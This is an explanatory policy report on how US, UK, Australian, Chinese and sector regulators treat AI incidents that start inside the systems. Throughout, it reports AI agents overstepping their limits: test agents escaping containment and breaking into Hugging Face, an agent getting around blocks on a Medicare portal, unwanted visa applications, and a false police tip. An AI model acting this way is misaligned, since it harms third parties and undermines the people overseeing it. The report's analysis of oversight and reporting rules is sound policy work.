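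Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the task force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other system failures, and recommend improvements, including ones possible under existing powers. Its review therefore covers all three origins of harm. It must report to the president within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Lee and Hedlin stress that it is not a regulator.

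The task force was issuing demands within days. After Anthropic disclosed the unwanted visa applications, it said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but did not specify the consequences.

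Anthropic had told the government about the visa applications itself. Its model submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August, and the State Department processed none of them. The case shows that a developer may disclose an incident voluntarily, but also that a duty to disclose "immediately" has little effect until somebody notices the incident. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before the company knew, and a duty to disclose immediately on detection would not have shortened that part.

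At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Clayton said on 17 October that mandatory reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also said that an agent's independence does not excuse its developer: "If your product does that, you are responsible." This is a clear political position on failures that start inside AI systems, but courts decide whether a company is liable, under laws that differ in what they require.

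By November the task force was giving more attention to incentives. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

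Accounts differ on who would benefit from this protection. According to Shorouk News, the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. The policy Geller describes would protect Hugging Face but give OpenAI no new reason to report. If Shorouk News is right, it could protect OpenAI too, which might produce more candid reports but would weaken the penalties for careless testing.

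### What the White House Accord obliges companies to do

On 29 September, shortly before he created the task force, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists four commitments:

- introduce strong internal controls to monitor AI capabilities
- form internal teams to carry out the controls
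- work with independent outside auditors
- create an independent committee to oversee the internal teams

The Accord directly addresses failures that start inside AI systems. The companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. That assessment covers failures that harm nobody, so in principle it goes further than most of SB 53's incident triggers.

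But Lee and Hedlin point out that the Accord does not require companies to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting incidents. A company could discover an escape, tell its auditor and board committee, and keep all its promises without informing the government. The auditor would depend on the company for its contract and access.

The companies have since agreed to some dates. Representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by the same date. CNA mentions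 no date for Michael's reporting process.

### Existing federal law

The administration believes that much of the necessary law already exists. Clayton said in September that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, together with the Justice Department and other agencies, could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports Trump's argument that federal law enforcement can handle bad actors who misuse the technology, but that argument doesn't address cases with no bad actor.

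The table applies three federal laws to a case in which a developer's own agent breaks into another company.

| Law | Who must report? | Must somebody have intended the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), reporting rule pending | The victim, if the law covers it | No |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law | Nobody | Yes |
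| Federal Trade Commission Act | Nobody | No |

#### Reporting cyber incidents to CISA

Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 to extend this duty to critical infrastructure. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still awaiting approval on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Covered organisations would generally have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred.

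CISA's draft rule on cyber incident reporting covers an estimated 300,000 organisations in 16 sectors. CISA says it will use the reports to help victims and warn other potential targets, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the duty to report falls on companies that become victims.

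If the July attack happened again, Hugging Face might have to report the break-in if the final rule covered the company. OpenAI would not have to report that break-in, even if the rule covered OpenAI, because it happened to another company. OpenAI could have to report its agents' takeover of its own package server, since it was the victim there as well as the operator. But it might argue that a test it launched on its own network was not the kind of intrusion Congress meant.

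The visa applications fit the law even less well. The State Department already has to report cyber incidents to CISA, but it said its systems were never compromised. An agent that submits false information through a public form may cause no cybersecurity incident to report.

Reports from victims could still help expose an agent whose developer has noticed nothing. Modal and Hugging Face each had evidence of the July attack before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. If both had reported promptly to CISA, it might have linked the reports. CISA's updated form covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, so victims' answers would describe an agent's methods. They might not reveal its origin, because a victim usually cannot tell an agent acting without instructions from one working for a criminal.

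The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which legally protects some defensive monitoring, was due to expire in December 2026. If it lapsed, companies might be more cautious about voluntarily exchanging evidence that could trace an agent to its developer.

#### Computer-crime law

Among other things, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Some of its provisions punish reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional. An AI agent is not a person under this law, so a prosecutor would look for intent in the people who ran it.

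That would be difficult in the July case. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified weakness in each test target. Its decision to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June is evidence that staff underestimated a risk, but not that anyone wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. The lack of evidence of intent probably answers Schneier's question about why OpenAI was not facing charges.

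The case would be stronger if employees had seen agents inside another company's systems and let them continue. The law therefore gives developers an awkward incentive to monitor their agents less, because close monitoring is more likely to create records of what staff knew.

The Justice Department's plans also focus on misuse. On 5 November it announced a task force to coordinate its work on AI. The task force's founding memorandum names foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will also develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and evaluating companies' compliance measures. That guidance could explain when recklessness with AI agents becomes a crime, but it could not remove the statute's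 intent requirement.

#### Consumer protection

Consumer law is better suited to failures that start inside AI systems because the FTC need not prove that a company meant to cause harm. Under the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC could call a company's safety claims deceptive if they misled consumers. It could call the company's safeguards unfair if they caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. The FTC can also compel a company to produce documents, which CAISI cannot do.

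An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the FTC may since have widened the inquiry to include the agents' escapes.

It is unclear whether those escapes broke consumer law. The known harm to Hugging Face's customers was small, and OpenAI did not sell the research model that ran most of the July agents. A deception case might be easier if OpenAI had told customers that it kept its agents contained. The FTC would have a clearer case against a company selling an agent that spent customers' money without permission.

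The FTC Act imposes no general duty to report incidents. FTC rules require only certain kinds of business to give notice of certain breaches of financial and health data. For most agent failures, the FTC must learn of the incident from the press, a complaint or the company itself before it can demand documents. Its chairman, Ferguson, helps lead the task force that has urged agencies to limit companies' liability, so the inquiry will be an early test of how far the administration means to enforce the laws it says are sufficient.

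## How do the UK, Australia, China and other countries cover such failures?

In most countries outside the European Union, AI developers have no legal duty to report their own systems' failures. Schwab and colleagues mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions up to 30 July 2026 and found that only EU law requires model providers to report serious incidents. Their sample excludes the United States and China. Several governments still study failures that start inside AI systems, often through bodies whose official remit is security.

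### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as CAISI in the United States, with a budget about six times as large but no more legal power. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI has no statutory mandate, tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot force a developer to change a model after a bad result.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. In all of these examples a person misuses the technology. A narrow reading of that focus would exclude an AI agent that breaks into a server without being told to.

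AISI has not adopted that reading. In April 2025, two months after the name change, its researchers published tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers without help, one way people could lose control of it. In July 2026, AISI disclosed nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents in ten of its own evaluation runs. Any institute that measures how well agents can hack will probably see some of them take unsanctioned actions.

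AISI's earlier name, the Safety Institute, didn't reflect its work any better. Its 2024 description of its methods, written under that name, is one of only two documents in the mapping that provide for "human uplift" tests. These measure how much a model adds to what a user could already do, so they mainly concern misuse. No British document in the mapping provides for tests of controllability, which check whether people can stop or override a system.

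In practice, a security mandate therefore does not exclude failures that start inside AI systems, but no law guarantees that AISI will keep studying them. Ministers could narrow its work with another announcement, and developers could stop submitting models.

The UK has no general AI statute. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but two years later Schwab and colleagues found no such law. They identified sixteen relevant British documents, of which only two are binding, and both apply to particular sectors. The UK's one reporting provision aimed at model providers is in a non-binding evaluation template, and it does not state which events should trigger the reporting procedure.

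If OpenAI's agents had broken into a British company in July, no AI law would have required OpenAI to report it to the UK AI Security Institute. Data protection or computer-misuse law might have applied, but the first depends on what the agents took and the second on what somebody intended.

### Australia's duties when an agent entered a health portal

Australia had a real case on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicines got around the blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI discovered this in August. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

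Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable, but he was criticizing bad conduct, and apparently not a missed legal deadline. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify anyone of such breaches, and that they would welcome a law requiring it. A duty to report breaches of personal data would probably not have helped either, because the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records.

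The legality of the intrusion itself is less certain. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and in September Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the case raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law. In November, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* stated that the agent had accessed the data without breaking any current law. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, says only that OpenAI probably committed no offence.

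The federal police have not settled whether the intrusion was lawful. They told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government knew about the intrusion and could have reported it, so the lack of an investigation is only weak evidence that the intrusion was lawful. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke suggested that the difficulty concerned knowledge when he said that no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for access that "our models" were not authorised to make, which concedes that the access was unauthorised but does not concede intent.

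#### Bodies with a partial mandate

A year earlier, The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) had warned that nobody in Australia was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI, although medical and aviation regulators could handle AI in their own fields. The article summarised a survey of 64 experts on five threats, including "unauthorised AI behaviour", in which an agent pursues goals its user did not set or exceeds its authority. For each threat, between 78% and 93% of the experts considered the government's measures inadequate. The same people wrote the article and produced the survey, and they were arguing for new regulation, but the Medicare case supports their point about responsibility.

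The government has since created the Australian AI Safety Institute, which monitors and tests new models, and the Office of AI, founded in July 2026, which oversees the design of national standards. Neither was a regulator when the breach became public. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models". She wants developers to test the methods an agent uses as well as whether it completes its task. Such testing would be useful for cases like Medicare, where the agent used a harmful method to carry out a harmless task.

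Like Britain's institute, Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), covers misbehaving AI agents. Its guidance with other agencies addresses risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as outside threats. In August, ASD (2026) applied this guidance to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not undo what it had done. The case is trivial, but it happened in ordinary use rather than in a laboratory test. ASD responded with advice to organisations and the public, since its guidance imposes no duty on whoever built the assistant.

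The Australian state of New South Wales has the most specific rules. State agencies adopting AI must use its 2026 assessment framework, which includes checks on whether a system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. The framework does not bind developers testing their own models, so it would not have applied to OpenAI in June.

#### What the Rapid Review recommended

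The Australian government ordered a "Rapid Review" in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November, but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public therefore does not know whether the review found that OpenAI had breached any duty, or how well the government's own departments responded. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review with ASD, the AI Safety Institute and other bodies, including Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered.

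Recommendation 3 is the most important for failures that start inside AI systems. It calls for the government to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". PM&C's *Terms of Reference* describe the review's subject as an "AI-driven cyber incident", but the recommendation lists misaligned behaviour separately from cyber incidents. An agent that exceeded its instructions without hacking anything could therefore be reportable. The published wording also sets no minimum level of harm, unlike most of California's triggers and the definition in the EU AI Act.

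But the review only recommended that officials consider such a rule. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and gives no start date. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations and says it will legislate, but for now a developer whose agent entered another portal would have the same discretion OpenAI had in June.

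Two other recommendations affect companies' incentives to report. Recommendation 4 concerns protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that these rules restrict how authorities can use voluntarily disclosed information in enforcement against the company that disclosed it. Recommendation 8 concerns criminal penalties, possibly including an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. These penalties could discourage reporting if a company feared that its report would be used to prosecute it.

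### China's divided authority

China's government has more practical power over developers than the British or Australian governments, but no single authority oversees AI safety. In Delo, Lee and Hedlin list four main bodies that share the work: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the industry ministry, the science ministry, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning. Other agencies are also involved.

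Chinese policy explicitly recognises failures that start inside AI systems. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk of AI. The framework is guidance and has no penalties of its own. Lee and Hedlin report that the Cyberspace Administration of China has recently called for monitoring of models' behaviour, safety testing, and safeguards against loss of control.

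The binding rules are older and mainly cover services for the public. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The duty applies whether a user asked for the content or the model produced it unprompted. But it concerns content, and an agent can break into a server without producing any illegal text. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a Chinese counterpart of OpenAI's unreleased research model.

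China's cybersecurity rules come closer to covering what an agent does. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. The rules cover incidents caused by software defects and failures as well as attacks, so an operator doesn't need to find a hacker before reporting. But the duty falls on the operator whose network suffers the incident, so, as with the pending American rule, a victim like Hugging Face would have to report rather than the developer of the agents.

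Lee and Hedlin argue that China's main weakness is a mismatch between authority and expertise. Some agencies cannot assess advanced models themselves, and many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most capable models or internal logs. But Lee and Hedlin give no example of an incident that the authorities missed.

The government can also act without a specific rule. It has sent CAC and planning officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on the release of the most advanced models, and a developer would find such a visit hard to ignore. But limits on release would not stop an agent from escaping during a test. Neither would a scheme that the developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI are preparing, which would sort models into green, yellow and red groups by whether they are safe to publish.

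### The mapping of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied what they call middle powers, which are economies that influence how AI is used but have no developer of the most advanced models. They covered the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including the UK, Australia, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and asked outside experts to check the results for every jurisdiction.

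The researchers counted a reporting provision only if it concerned serious incidents as defined by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). That definition covers nearly the same four kinds of harm as the EU AI Act, but also includes serious harm to communities and breaches of laws protecting labour and intellectual property rights. The Medicare intrusion, which Albanese called minor, would probably not qualify. A country's reporting rule could therefore meet the researchers' test without requiring anyone to report an agent that broke into a government website.

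The search produced 105 records on incident reporting. Of these, 27 were operative provisions and 78 were confirmed absences of such a provision. The table shows who would have to report in six of the jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions | Who would report | Binding and in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 5 | Providers of models or systems | 3 |
| India | 5 | Online intermediaries, suppliers, deployers and a public authority | 1, on intermediaries |
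| Brazil | 4 | Courts and, under a pending bill, providers | 1, on courts |
| Israel | 3 | Deployers and financial bodies | None |
| Japan | 2 | A public body and its supplier | None |
| South Korea | 1 | Financial companies | None |

"Operative" is too strong a word for some of the 27 provisions, such as recommendations, parts of bills that have not passed, and promises to build a reporting system later. Only six set a deadline in hours or days, and 19 name no consequence for failing to report. Counting three binding provisions for the EU also overstates what applies today, because two of them concern high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

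The 78 absences are probably individual documents with no reporting provision, since the sample has only twenty jurisdictions. If so, a country that publishes many guidelines could add many absences. The two figures therefore do not show that about a quarter of countries require reports. The count by jurisdiction is more informative. Eight of the twenty have no reporting provision, and France and Germany have only those that EU law gives them.

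Even where the mapping found no rule, an incident could still be illegal or become known, because the mapping covered only rules aimed at general-purpose AI and excluded defence and national security. A general duty to report hacked servers, for example, could apply to an AI incident without appearing in the data. The mapping also does not show whether companies obey the rules. One Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so a Japanese guideline may have more effect than its legal status suggests.

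The researchers' test left out duties to report near misses, so we can't tell from the 27 provisions how common such duties are. In their wider reading, however, they found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the documents. They based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which makes the EU's top score less surprising.

Of 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a particular use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. Bans on uses fit deliberate misuse by people better than failures that start inside a system, because they are harder to apply to an agent that acts without instructions. Prohibitions aimed at loss of control exist mainly in advisory ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates. India's AI guidelines are more practical, calling for human approval before a system takes a critical action on its own, but they are not binding either.

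### Binding duties in South Korea and Brazil

South Korea has gone further than any other country in the sample in regulating developers through its own legislation. Its AI Framework Act of 2025 and its implementing decree require developers to assess and manage risk. As in the EU, some duties depend on how much computing power a developer used to train the model. The duties begin before release, so a Korean developer may have to consider how its model could fail before anyone outside the company has used it.

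The Act does not name loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. Neither the Act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. A developer could be legally required to manage the risk that its agents escape, but have no duty under the Act to tell the government if they do. The country's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

Brazil's AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years, but a binding resolution already requires Brazilian courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. Failure to report can lead to a corrective order. The rule could cover a failure that nobody intended, such as a drafting tool inventing a precedent. It applies only within the judiciary, and the reports go to another part of the state.

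South Korea may soon close part of the gap in its coverage. When Schwab and colleagues finished their research, the government was consulting on a draft notice for operators of models above the Act's computing threshold.

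## How do regulators of medical devices, vehicles and finance handle failures from within?

Medical devices, cars and banks' computer systems failed without an attacker long before AI agents existed. US regulators have rules for such failures, and those rules now apply to many AI products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) require companies to report certain events even if the cause is not yet known. Bank regulators rely more on examining how a bank controls its models.

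| | Medical devices | Automated vehicles | Banks' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to report | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | A crash with specified harm, if the system was on in the 30 seconds before | No model error as such; only serious computer incidents |
| Who reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Manufacturers and operators named in NHTSA's order | The bank |
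| Deadline | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days in urgent cases; 10 working days for hospitals | 5 days for serious crashes | 36 hours after the bank determines that the incident qualifies |
| Power to stop | The FDA can order a recall | NHTSA can order a recall | Regulators can order a bank to end an unsafe practice |

### Medical devices

A manufacturer must report to the FDA when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, it must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause either. Suppose a diagnostic program labels a scan with a visible tumour as clear, but a radiologist notices in time to prevent harm. The manufacturer probably still has to report the error, because the next radiologist might not notice. SB 53 and the EU AI Act largely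 lack such a rule for near misses.

Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a medical device manufacturer's 30 days to report start when it receives information "from any source" that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event, even without proof. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a company generally becomes aware of an event as soon as any of its employees does.

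Under New York's AI law, by contrast, the reporting period appears to start only when the developer decides that an event qualifies. If a rule like the FDA's had covered the agents' escape to the internet in May, OpenAI's reporting period would have started when one of its teams noticed the escape, even though senior staff did not yet understand its significance.

Besides reporting each event, a device manufacturer must investigate it, evaluate its cause and send a supplementary report if it learns more. An event must be reported whether it results from a malfunction, poor design, bad labelling or user error, so a company can't delay a report while it argues with a hospital over whether the software or the nurse was at fault. FindLaw's *When I submit a report* reproduces a provision that lets a manufacturer deny that its report admits fault, and the eCFR contains the same protection for reports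 about devices that a company corrects or removes from use.

The weak point in reporting is the hospital, where staff are most likely to see an AI program make a mistake. Hospitals must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but a serious injury only to the manufacturer, if they know who it is. The FDA notes that they don't have to report malfunctions, and the hospital rules don't cover doctors' offices. In the example of the missed tumour, the manufacturer's duty would begin only if the radiologist or someone else chose to tell the company.

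The rules also apply only to devices that a company markets, so a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous error in an unreleased diagnostic model does not have to file this kind of report. The same limit may keep unreleased models outside the EU AI Act.

The reporting trigger has the same wording in June 2026 as it did in 2021, although the FDA has changed the quality rules around it. Manufacturers must check complaints for reportable events. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* explains that the requirements for handling complaints are now mainly in an international standard, ISO 13485.

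Generative AI may need larger changes. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA's device centre acknowledged that its usual testing methods may not suit generative devices, because there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to sample (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). If tests before release catch fewer errors, the FDA will depend more on hospital reports after release.

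The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to adapt its reporting system to bias, hallucinations (invented facts) and model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Drift is particularly hard to report because a program's accuracy can slip slightly across thousands of scans without any single scan looking like a malfunction, and a doctor who sees one wrong answer has no reason to suspect the rest. Industry groups told the FDA that its existing controls were enough. They may be right about devices that fail visibly, but the failures the association describes leave nothing obvious to report.

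### Automated vehicles

In June 2021, NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It sent the order to 108 companies, including AI and software firms as well as carmakers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers systems that do the driving themselves and "Level 2" systems, which assist a driver who must keep watching the road.

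Companies need almost no judgement to decide whether they must report a crash to NHTSA. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that a crash on a public road counts if the automated driving system was engaged during the 30 seconds before impact and the crash caused a listed result, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an air bag going off. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* adds crashes involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The company must still report the crash if a driver took control ten seconds before hitting somebody, or if there is evidence that another car caused it.

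Before the order, NHTSA received few timely notices of such crashes, and the notices varied by manufacturer. NHTSA says it uses the reports to check whether companies are meeting their duty to keep vehicles free of dangerous defects. If it finds a defect, it can have the vehicles repaired or taken off public roads. The order also covers makers of prototypes, so testing a car doesn't exempt a company from reporting a crash on a public road. No comparable rule covered OpenAI's unreleased research model.

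On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, but left out the dragging. It recalled the software in its 950 vehicles that November, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports.

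The driver of another car started the accident, but the Cruise taxi then moved again with somebody underneath it. NHTSA's reporting trigger doesn't depend on cause, so Cruise had to report the crash whatever it thought of its own software. But its report left out that the taxi had moved again, which was the only part of the event that began inside the system. A simple trigger can therefore get a company to report promptly, but the report may still be incomplete.

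NHTSA has since relaxed some requirements. The 2021 order gave companies 24 hours to report the most serious crashes, and the 2025 version gives them five days. It also no longer requires them to report a crash involving a Level 2 system solely because the car was towed, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. Consumer Reports argued that NHTSA should have addressed underreporting instead of cutting requirements. Dropping minor crashes saves companies work, but it also removes cases in which an error that can cause a serious crash happened to do less damage.

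Mondaq reported in October 2025 that the order would expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to make it permanent. The order remained in effect after that date, and a 2026 filing by the Department of Transportation still describes reporting as mandatory. NHTSA accepted comments until 25 June 2026 on extending and modifying the programme. Consumer Reports called mandatory reporting "essential to the agency's safety mandate" in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

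### Banks and trading firms

Banks use models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. Since 2011, regulators have published advice on managing the risk of errors in these models. The Federal Reserve issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), on 17 April, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

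The guidance suits failures that start inside a system because it defines model risk by the bad consequences of relying on a model, without requiring an attacker. It recommends testing a model before use, comparing its outputs with real events, and having independent experts challenge it. It calls for the same care with models bought from other companies. It also warns that even an accurate model becomes risky when a bank uses it for something other than its intended purpose.

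The regulators' guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The regulators call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management practices to cover these systems, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that bankers would have to sort out the problems of agents on their own.

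The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November, answers part of that objection. It suggests matching controls to the harm an agent could do and to its freedom to act. A simple agent that can initiate payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches for agents that act incorrectly among the framework's themes.

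Under the OCC's framework, a bank may specify in writing an agent's purpose and what it may do. Activity outside that purpose can count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). An examiner could therefore object when an agent exceeds its authority, even if nobody has lost money yet.

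Neither the April guidance nor the November framework creates binding rules. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from the guidance, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

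A separate rule adopted in 2021 requires a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted its services, or probably will. The rule covers accidents as well as attacks. But an AI agent that pays the wrong customers unnoticed can do a lot of damage without disrupting services. The rule also gives the bank time to decide whether an event qualifies, as New York's AI law does.

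Securities law puts more weight on who is responsible. Brokers must supervise the automated systems they use and name the people in charge of that supervision, according to the National Law Review, and they can't escape liability by blaming the software. In August 2012, before modern AI agents, a faulty order system at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million the next year for inadequate safeguards, without having to find an intruder or show that anyone at the firm wanted the trades.

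### Reporting before the cause is known

The device and vehicle rules are triggered by events that people can observe when they happen, such as an injury or an air bag going off. Investigators can decide afterwards whether the software, the user or somebody else was responsible. California's deception trigger instead requires the developer to judge its model's conduct first.

A rule that depends on an incident's origin would have been useless during the week in July when Hugging Face was investigating an intruder it could not identify. A rule based on the intrusion itself would have worked immediately for Hugging Face, but not for OpenAI.

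When companies report this early, some reports will concern patients whose device worked properly or crashes that the software could not have avoided. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how often AI fails, and the regulator needs staff to sort them. Because companies still write the reports, the regulator also needs ways to check them, as it did with Cruise.

### What does not carry over to general-purpose agents

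Device law defines a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or "otherwise perform as intended". The intended use is whatever the company labels or markets the device for. A general-purpose agent may book a flight and then edit a database, so its developer can't list every correct action in advance. The OCC's approach avoids part of this problem by looking at the purpose the bank chose. It would also have suited the July test, since OpenAI had set its agents clear limits. It would be less useful for a personal assistant whose owner gives it vague instructions and access to a credit card.

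Sector regulators also divide responsibility by type of product, while AI agents move between sectors. Of the 2026 incidents, a medical regulator could have claimed jurisdiction over at most one, the intrusion into Australia's health portal, and that claim would have been weak because the portal was not a medical device. The developer would also have had to work out which regulator to call while the agent was still running.

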